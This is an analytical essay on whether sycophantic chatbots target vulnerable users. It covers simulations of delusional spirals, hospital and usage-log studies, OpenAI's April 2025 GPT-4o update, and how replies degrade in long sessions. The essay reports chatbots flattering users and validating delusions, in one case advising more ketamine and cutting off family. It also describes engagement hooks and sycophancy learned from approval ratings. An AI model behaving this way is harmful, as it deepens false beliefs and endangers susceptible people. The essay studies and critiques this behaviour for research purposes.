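Each claim that vaccines are safe multiplies her odds on safety by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each claim that they are dangerous divides those odds by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more claims of danger than of safety, she is over 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral and count it even if she later recovers. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 sycophancy rates between 0 and 1.

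With an impartial bot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. An unlucky run of misleading facts can still cause one, but under these settings the probability is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. When a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common, though under these settings they can affect at most about 3 percent of users, however long the conversation. When all the replies were sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The bot only reflected the user's opinion back to her and told her nothing about vaccines, so she was as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

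At a rate of 80 percent, the sample conversations split sharply, with some users quickly becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. An early misleading claim makes the user slightly more likely to state the false opinion, which makes another misleading claim more likely. To check that this feedback mattered, the researchers tested a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused significantly fewer spirals at every rate above zero.

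The settings also imply a tipping point when one reply in six is sycophantic. If the user is convinced of the falsehood, impartial replies correct her 60 percent of the time and sycophantic replies never do. Above that threshold, she hears more confirmation than correction, and her false belief tends to sustain itself.

### What this means for a claim of targeting

At a sycophancy rate of 10 percent, all the catastrophic harm falls on at most about 3 percent of the simulated users, who were no different from the others at the start. This harm is more concentrated than in the worked example, but any rare disaster falls entirely on the few people it happens to. The concentration is therefore a less useful result than what an investigator would find in the transcripts.

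At a sycophancy rate of 80 percent, a user convinced that vaccines are dangerous hears support for that view in 88 percent of rounds, while a user convinced that vaccines are safe hears support for the view that they are dangerous in 8 percent. This elevenfold difference comes from applying the same rule to different messages. If an investigator classified users as vulnerable because they had ended up deluded, the bot would appear to have treated vulnerable people far worse than others. To avoid this, the investigator has to classify users by something present before their conversations went wrong.

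The simulation may also help explain why some people in the reported cases had no apparent history of mental illness, a difficulty that Halassa acknowledged. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no such history who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. An unlucky start followed by feedback could lead an ordinary person to such beliefs. But someone without a diagnosis may still be more susceptible than average, so cases like his don't confirm the simulation.

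### When the user knows about sycophancy, or the bot can't lie

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then uses what the bot tells her to estimate the rate and the truth about vaccines together. On average she learns roughly how sycophantic it is and discounts its claims accordingly.

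This made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate, affecting on the order of 1 percent of users or less. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the rate was between 10 and 50 percent. From 60 percent upward they became rarer again, because the user can easily tell that a bot is sycophantic when it agrees nearly all the time. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous to this user because it is right often enough to keep some of her trust.

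Knowing about sycophancy doesn't reliably protect real people either. Chandra and colleagues report that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

The second remedy forbids the bot to make anything up. It can still choose which of its two facts to report, and in 64 percent of rounds at least one of them points away from the truth. The restriction makes spirals less common among unsuspecting users, but even a sycophancy rate of 10 percent raises them significantly above the impartial level. The tipping point for a convinced user rises from about 17 percent sycophantic replies to about 42 percent. Against an informed user, the truthful bot causes more spirals than the one that can invent claims, probably because selective reporting is harder for her to detect. A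 reviewer who checks a chatbot's statements one by one for accuracy could therefore miss this harm.

### Other evidence for the same mechanism

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a similar tipping point with different mathematics. They calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying how strongly the bot echoes the user by how much the user loves flattery. An undecided user stays roughly undecided if the feedback is below a threshold, but above it even the slightest initial leaning grows into a firm conviction.

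This matters for the log split because two people using the same bot can be on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the bot's echo has strength 1. Someone whose love of flattery is 0.9 settles back into doubt, while someone at 1.1 becomes locked into one view or the other. Their love of flattery differs by a factor of only 1.2, but the second person may end up deluded and the first will not. A small measured difference in susceptibility could therefore still explain a large difference in harm. The work is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured these quantities in real users.

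*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) combines a theory with an experiment. In the theory, the bot picks examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user states, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across all users then stays where it began, while each user becomes more and more certain. If everyone starts out 70 percent sure of the truth, about 70 percent end up certain of it and 30 percent end up certain of something false. A survey that tracked only the average would show no change.

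In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. After each guess, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who got random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale in the default group and fell by 56.8 points in the random group. Explicitly instructing the chatbot to confirm people's guesses produced much the same results as its default behaviour.

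A standard chatbot can make people surer of a wrong idea even if they have no special vulnerability. But the experiment used a three-round puzzle with nothing at stake. It didn't test whether a few participants would go on to extreme certainty while the rest recovered, the split that would concentrate harm under the theory.

### What the idealised user leaves out

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal Bayesian user as an upper limit on how well real people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That claim is too strong for the unsuspecting user, because she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. Someone who stubbornly ignores chatbots, or asks a doctor about vaccines, would be safer. The simulation shows that identical users can end up with very different beliefs, but not how often this happens to real people.

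The sycophancy rate is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 percent for leading models as an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in that test behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. The rate of replies that mislead the user could therefore be well below the suggested range, and newer models may have different rates.

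The simulation tracks only how sure one user is of her belief about one question. It leaves out consequences such as losing sleep, withdrawing from friends or quitting a job. The simulated bot only offers evidence, while real chatbots also flatter the person. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which came from people caught in such spirals, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of its messages. Someone who is told they are a genius may keep believing it for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

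Every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds, so differences in exposure don't affect the results. Real users can choose when to stop. If those who feel validated keep talking for weeks while the others lose interest after ten minutes, uniform sycophancy would concentrate harm more than it does in the simulation.

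## What records of real use can show

The worked examples used invented figures. Someone judging a real claim of targeting should first find out how much harm there is, who suffers it, and out of how many people. Companies' conversation logs can help because they contain the chatbot's replies, though they rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. Hospital patient records can also help, but they usually describe what happened to the patient without including what the chatbot wrote. Each of the main studies so far uses one or the other.

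### How common signs of vulnerability are

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale measured the user's vulnerability. Three others measured the risk that the conversation would distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgment or take over their decisions.

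Users showed severe vulnerability, such as being in acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Severe potential to distort reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Even if all of those conversations involved severely vulnerable users, roughly three quarters of the conversations with such users would have been free of severe distortion. Claude therefore did not routinely distort reality in this way for people in crisis, though it may have done so more often with them than with others.

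These are shares of conversations, not of people. If Mark has 30 conversations in a week and Anna has one, he counts 30 times. For privacy reasons, the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether the distorting conversations came from many users or a few.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent would be at least 560,000 people.

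OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count, because even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose that for every 10,000 users, 2 have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the detector flags those 2 plus 5 healthy users. The company would report a rate of 0.07 percent, although most of the users it counted would be healthy.

OpenAI also estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure leaves out everything else the flagged users write, which could be hundreds of messages about work or physics. So although it is smaller than the 0.07 percent of users who were flagged, it doesn't show that they write less than average. To estimate their exposure, an investigator would need the total number of messages they sent, which OpenAI's post doesn't give.

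### What hospital records add

In the Danish study mentioned at the beginning, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric patients' electronic records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a press release from early 2026, the search covered nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use. The news site PsyPost reports that the search turned up 181 notes about 126 patients, and that two of the researchers read them all. The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

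The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the 54,000 whose records were searched and 30 percent of those whose notes mentioned chatbots. Neither figure measures the risk that chatbots pose to patients who use them, because the number of users among the 54,000 is unknown. If a quarter used chatbots, 38 cases would be about 0.3 percent of users, and if only 2 percent did, 3.5 percent. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that estimates for patients are largely absent. The count of 38 is also probably too low, since it includes only cases that staff wrote down.

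In a larger American study from October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers who read the notes judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use.

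Of the 28 patients with worsened psychosis, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the harmless users and 29 percent of those with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable in the early phase of psychotic illness. This is plausible, but the 61 percent figure doesn't measure what share of first-episode patients chatbots harmed, which may be tiny. Doctors may also ask more questions during a first episode, and so hear about chatbot use that they would miss in a patient with long-standing schizophrenia.

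Someone having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
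| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations showing severe vulnerability | 1.5 million Claude conversations | about 0.33% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Active ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whom chatbot use seems to have harmed | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use seems to have worsened | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 0.013% |

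The two figures of 0.07 percent are unrelated, because one counts people who may be ill, whether or not the chatbot harmed them, and the other counts harm among people who were already ill. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's estimates, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, which isn't comparable to OpenAI's share of users in one week.

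The two hospital studies show that doctors see cases of harm, and that these involve a small fraction of psychiatric patients. Because both studies included only people with mental illness, they can't show how concentrated harm is in that group.

### Did the Danish study find targeting?

Fortune's article on the Danish study, *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026), paraphrases Østergaard as warning that chatbots "are designed to target those most vulnerable". But in the remarks it quotes, he says that chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user’s beliefs", which is dangerous for somebody who has a delusion or is developing one. He is describing uniform sycophancy that does more harm to susceptible people.

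The study couldn't have supported the paraphrase, because patient records don't show what developers intended or how chatbots reply to other people. The researchers also stress that they did not document a direct causal link between chatbot use and the patients' deterioration.

### Do vulnerable users get worse replies?

Sharma and colleagues, who had transcripts of the conversations, found that the potential for harm rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. Targeting would produce this pattern, but so would uniform sycophancy if vulnerable users ask for more validation. The measurement is also a problem, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same transcript.

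This can create a correlation even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. The definitions overlap, because a chatbot can only confirm a delusion if the user voices one, and voicing a delusion is a sign of vulnerability. Two of the three scales for harm also depend largely on what the user does. For example, a conversation gets the worst grade for moral judgment if the user systematically hands moral decisions to the chatbot. A desperate person who does that may raise the grades for both vulnerability and harm, almost regardless of how the chatbot replies.

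Differences in transcript length can also make vulnerability and potential for harm appear related. Suppose half of all conversations are short and half are long. The rater flags vulnerability in 1 percent of the short ones and 10 percent of the long ones, because people reveal more about themselves over time. It flags potential for harm at the same two rates, and among conversations of the same length the two flags are unrelated. When the researcher pools all the conversations, 9.2 percent of those flagged for vulnerability are also flagged for potential for harm, against 5.3 percent of the others.

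The vulnerability may also result from the conversation. Most of the conversations that distorted reality escalated, and a user who was calm at the start may have been in crisis by the end. Finally, an alarming user may lead the rater to judge the replies more harshly. The researchers checked the grades against human judgments, and over 95 percent were within one level. But on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. The check also doesn't show whether errors on one scale correlate with errors on another.

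The correlation may still be real, but we can't use it to measure how much the chatbot's replies depend on signs of susceptibility. In a better design, one rater would grade vulnerability from the user's earliest messages, and a second would grade the replies with the signs of vulnerability removed.

The study's finding on approval is also ambiguous. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This is worrying for any company that trains on such ratings, but as the payoff example showed, training favours targeting only if other users prefer better replies. An investigator would therefore want approval rates for harmful and harmless replies, measured separately for vulnerable users and other users.

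There is better evidence that the user's topic affects the replies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these 38,000 conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back against Claude and 9 percent when they didn't.

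Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so the rate for all other topics together must be about 7 percent. Someone who asks only about relationships would encounter sycophancy nearly four times as often as someone who never asks about them. That is close to the fourfold difference in requests that the worked example assumed. Pushback explains little of the gap in sycophancy. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and 15 percent of the others, which by itself would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point.

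So ordinary differences in what people discuss can produce large differences in replies. But people who ask about relationships may be more distressed, and Anthropic's figures don't separate the effects of topic and distress. Filtering for unique users removes most of the difference in exposure between users, because someone with 50 conversations counts only once.

### Why reported cases can look like targeting

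Many claims of targeting rest on news stories and medical case reports, which include only people who came to harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a narrative review, summarises 36 cases that Chung and colleagues collected from the media. Heavy use, loneliness, existing mental illness and chatbots that validated harmful beliefs recur. Such a collection would look much the same if the chatbots had treated everyone alike.

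Suppose 1,000 vulnerable people and 1,000 others tell a chatbot about the same dangerous plan, and it encourages 30 percent of each group. Of the 300 vulnerable people it encourages, 30 end up in hospital, and nobody else comes to harm. A journalist who finds those 30 will see that all of them were vulnerable and that the chatbot encouraged every one. To see that the chatbot wasn't targeting vulnerable people, the journalist would also have to find the 700 vulnerable people it didn't encourage and the 300 others it did, none of whom make the news. The 19 donated chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* have the same limitation.

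*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. Single cases often have other causes as well. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, but not the primary one. They call for long-term studies of whole populations. Case reports can still show that something is possible, and testers can take realistic messages from a full transcript and try them on the chatbot again.

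### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that changes its model for everyone at once creates a natural experiment. The users are mostly the same before and after, so a sudden change in the replies probably comes from the model. OpenAI made such a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it says 500 million people were using each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

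The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Tests before release had not caught the problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but standard evaluations generally looked good, none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

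This training included approval from the users themselves, which produced targeting in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. But OpenAI describes a general change in the model's personality, which was obvious within days. That suggests sycophancy increased for a broad range of users. It doesn't rule out a larger increase for susceptible users, because the metrics OpenAI describes were aggregates.

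Hospital records can't fill this gap. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 cases (86 percent) came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but say their design can't establish causation. About 57 percent of the study period also followed the release, and growing chatbot use and greater awareness among doctors could explain why the share of cases was higher than that. The faulty update came almost a year after the release and lasted less than a week. At a rate of 28 cases in 40 months, the hospital would expect about a tenth of a case in that time.

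### What a before-and-after comparison should show

Uniform sycophancy predicts that an update like this makes replies worse for all users who make the same requests. Targeting predicts that replies get worse mainly for users who show signs of susceptibility. The table shows how often replies would be harmful in each case. The numbers are invented, with the same starting rates of 2 and 8 percent as the earlier worked example. One in nine requests from ordinary users is for reassurance, compared with seven in nine from vulnerable users. Before the update, 10 percent of replies to requests for reassurance are harmful, compared with 1 percent of replies to other requests.

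| | Ordinary users, all requests | Vulnerable users, all requests | Ordinary users, reassurance only | Vulnerable users, reassurance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| After, if uniform sycophancy doubles | 4% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| After, if the model learns targeting | 2% | 16% | 10% | 20% |

The first two columns can mislead. When uniform sycophancy doubles, the rate rises by 2 percentage points for ordinary users and by 8 for vulnerable ones, which might look like targeting. Comparing ratios can mislead too. If an update tripled the harmful replies to requests for reassurance and changed nothing else, the overall rate would roughly double for ordinary users (to 4.2 percent) and almost triple for vulnerable ones (to 23.6 percent). Only a comparison within the same kind of request shows that the model still treats both groups alike.

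Counting harm instead of harmful replies would also mislead. In the worked example, vulnerable users bear about 80 percent of the harm even without targeting, so psychiatric admissions after a bad update would rise mostly among them under either explanation.

As with the average test scores discussed earlier, targeting would barely change the overall rate. With 2 percent of users vulnerable and each user counted equally, the rate would rise only from 2.12 to 2.28 percent. The developer also has to identify the vulnerable users from what they wrote before the update.

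### The retirement of GPT-4o

The later removal of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). By the time OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

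By then, the remaining GPT-4o users were self-selected. Some had told OpenAI that they preferred the model's warmth, and The Decoder writes that some people had become attached to it. If these users suffered more harm than other ChatGPT users, the model might be responsible, or people at greater risk might have been more likely to keep choosing it. The published figures don't show how far the 0.1 percent overlaps with the similarly small shares of users in crisis.

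Comparing the same people before and after GPT-4o's retirement would remove some of this bias. But losing the model may have distressed those who were attached to it, and others may have used ChatGPT less or moved to another service. Changes in the replies would be easier to interpret than changes in users' health. If GPT-4o had targeted susceptible users, the switch to its successor should have improved replies to them much more than replies to other users making the same requests.

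### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published such a breakdown. OpenAI's two accounts of the April 2025 update contain no results by user group. Its October 2025 post reports that a newer version of GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 percent fewer undesired replies in sensitive conversations, but gives no figure for replies to other users. These numbers would cover only the vulnerable users in the table.

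The October changes also complicate later tests. OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, and ChatGPT now sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so a user who mentions not having slept for four days might get a reply from a different model. An outside tester who sees better replies to vulnerable users could be measuring the effect of this routing, and the original model could still behave badly when the routing fails.

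Sharma and colleagues tracked conversations that Claude users submitted with feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The potential for harm seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But factors such as vulnerability and dependence also became more common, so different people may have been giving feedback. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

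Anthropic's study of personal guidance came closer to the right design. The company took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them, so the users' messages stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics. Some of this improvement could be due to chance, because the company picked conversations in which earlier models did badly. Anthropic broke the results down by topic but not by the user's vulnerability. It could add that breakdown with the same conversations if a separate rater graded vulnerability from the users' messages alone.

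## Checking the effect of long sessions

Vulnerable users may get a higher proportion of harmful replies simply because their conversations are longer. This can happen only if the chatbot's replies get worse as any conversation gets longer. Otherwise, longer sessions would bring more harmful replies but not a higher proportion of them.

Suppose that 5 percent of replies are harmful up to the fiftieth reply in a conversation, and 20 percent after that, whoever the user is. Suppose also that half of the replies to vulnerable users come after the fiftieth, compared with 5 percent of the replies to other users.

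| | Early replies that are harmful | Late replies that are harmful | Replies that come late | All replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 5% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Other users | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5.75% |

The overall rate is more than twice as high for vulnerable users, although the chatbot treats both groups alike at every stage.

Dividing sessions into only two stages, early and late, may not be enough to separate the effect of long sessions from targeting. Suppose that replies after the 50th count as late, and that for all users, 15 percent of replies 51 to 200 are harmful and 25 percent of those after that. If half of the late replies to vulnerable users come after the 200th, 20 percent of the late replies they receive are harmful. If other users never get past 200 replies, the figure for them is 15 percent. An investigator would then find a gap of 5 percentage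 points without any targeting.

Frequent sessions and long sessions have different effects. Thirty chats of ten messages give a user as much exposure as one chat of 300, but only the long chat reaches the stage where replies get worse, unless memory carries material from one chat to the next.

Heavy use matters even if replies never get worse. If each reply independently has a 1 percent chance of being seriously harmful, someone who gets 10 replies has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one, and someone who gets 300 has about a 95 percent chance. A collection of people who have received a seriously harmful reply will therefore consist largely of heavy users.

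### Do replies get worse as conversations grow?

There is decent evidence that chatbot behavior worsens over short conversations, but much less for conversations of several hundred messages. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy in five models, found that 6.99 percent of replies were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53 percent in single-turn ones. Four of the models showed this difference, but the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1 percent in both settings, so a multi-turn conversation doesn't inevitably make a model more sycophantic. Simulated audits, described later, also find that risk rises from turn to turn.

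Most tests use short conversations, but *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply. It describes behaviour under such prolonged pressure as underexplored.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. After the debate, 54.7 percent of GPT-5's stated positions had shifted, compared with 24.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also varied the length of conversations in which one model tried to persuade the other. Stated positions shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, but the models' choices of what to do kept shifting in later rounds. A tester who only asks a chatbot for its opinion could miss this later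 change.

A shift isn't necessarily harmful, and the partner in these conversations was another model making arguments, not a distressed person. But the experiment shows that a model's positions can change a great deal without any sign that its partner is vulnerable.

The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length. When GPT-5 did its own research on a political topic instead of debating, only 1.7 percent of its stated positions shifted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that long neutral text didn't make the models they tested more sycophantic. So the number of turns is partly a proxy for what the user and the chatbot have said so far, which may differ between Anna and Mark even when both are on their fiftieth message.

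In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest, but the post doesn't give failure rates by conversation length or separate the effect of length from the effect of what people write in long conversations.

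Later versions of ChatGPT may behave differently. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that an updated model was over 95 percent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates to help it detect risk from subtle cues that emerge over time. If they work, longer conversations give ChatGPT more chances to detect that a user is in trouble and respond more carefully. So an investigator can't assume that a decline measured in 2025 still exists, or that it is equally steep for everyone.

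### What very long chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines some of the longest conversations that researchers have studied. Jared Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They recruited participants through a survey about whether chatbots could unintentionally cause harm, which they advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

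The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. About half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and together they contain at most about 9 percent of the messages. An investigator who samples conversations at random will therefore mostly see short ones, even though these users spent most of their time in long ones. One participant accounts for 31 percent of the messages, so any average over messages depends heavily on that person.

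Moore and colleagues used a language model to label each message, for example as expressing romantic interest. They then tested whether each kind of message predicted how much longer the conversation would last:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the label, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

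The regression would give this result whether or not declarations of love keep people talking. Halfway through any conversation, the number of messages remaining is half the total. Holding the completed fraction fixed therefore compares the total lengths of the conversations in which the labelled and unlabelled messages occur.

Suppose Mark has a 20-message chat about taxes and a 400-message role play full of declarations of love, and the role play would have been just as long without them. Halfway through each conversation, 10 messages remain in the tax chat and 200 in the role play. The romantic messages therefore appear to make the conversation twenty times as long, although they had no effect on its length.

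The regression also has no separate terms for individual users, so someone who likes both romance and long chats would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their work shows correlations and that such topics could either promote excessive use or result from it. Their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations" is therefore too strong.

Of the 14 participants who provided more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their history. If the chatbot had steadily drawn these people in, their conversations might have grown longer over the months. The finding is only weak evidence against that, because each person's longest conversation reveals little about the overall trend.

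The logs can't establish targeting either, because they include no unharmed users for comparison. A separate model of influence, fitted to the same logs and discussed below, addresses whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusions.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a chatbot's design from differences between its users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

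The researchers did not randomise how long people talked to the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, and a small number used it far more than the rest. Those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) draws on a randomised trial and on data from ordinary ChatGPT use. It reports that the few trial participants who used ChatGPT for far longer than required were more likely to end with lower emotional well-being than they started with. Total usage time also predicted emotional engagement with the chatbot better than any other factor the researchers found.

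These findings are consistent with vulnerable people choosing longer sessions, but also with long sessions harming people. Other events could also produce the same pattern, such as a breakup in the second week that leads someone to talk to the chatbot more and makes them lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't remove the effect of the breakup.

The random assignments affected how long people talked. Those using text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. So a design can lengthen use by about 40 percent even when it is the same for everyone who receives it. People who could talk about anything also talked longer than those with assigned topics.

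The main analysis adjusted for time spent, so it compared people in different groups as if they had talked for the same length of time. In this comparison, voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. If the voice led people to talk longer and the extra time made them lonelier, the adjustment removes that part of the voice's effect.

Adjusting for time also undermines the randomisation. A person who types to a text chatbot for 15 minutes a day may be lonelier to begin with than one who spends the same time with an engaging voice. When the researchers let the effect of voice vary with time spent, the advantages of voice faded among heavy users, but this analysis still depends on time that participants chose. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would measure the total effect of voice.

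The trial wasn't designed to detect targeting. It did not compare the replies that susceptible users and other users got to the same requests, and even its heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

### How adjusting for length can hide targeting

An investigation of targeting can run into the same problem. Suppose lonely users stay longer and give more approval when a chatbot ends its replies with a hook, such as a plea not to leave or a promise to reveal something important, and the chatbot has learned to use these hooks mainly with users who seem lonely. Without hooks, Mark would stop after 60 replies, but with them he stays for 100. As in the earlier example, 5 percent of the first 50 replies and 20 percent of later replies are harmful. The grader counts only encouragement of bad ideas as harmful, not the hooks.

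Without hooks, Mark would get an average of 4.5 harmful replies, 2.5 early and 2 late. With hooks, he gets 12.5, so the chatbot's selective use of hooks causes 8 of them. But an investigator who compares him with other users at the same stage finds no difference.

Leaving out the adjustment leads to the opposite mistake, because a chatbot would then seem to target anyone who likes long conversations. Sessions can run long both because vulnerable users tend to talk longer and because the chatbot prolongs them. If the investigator knows only the total length, no adjustment can separate these two causes.

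A company that trained its chatbot to maximise time spent would reward hooks directly. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. But hooks could also emerge from training on thumbs-up ratings if lonely users like replies that urge them to stay.

### How to separate chosen length from prolonged length

An investigator can avoid this mistake by combining four checks. The table shows what each explanation predicts for users who make the same requests, assuming that replies get worse as a session gets longer and that the grader doesn't count hooks as harmful.

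| Check | Susceptible users choose long sessions | The chatbot gives them worse replies | The chatbot prolongs their sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare replies at the same turn | No gap | More harmful replies to susceptible users | No gap |
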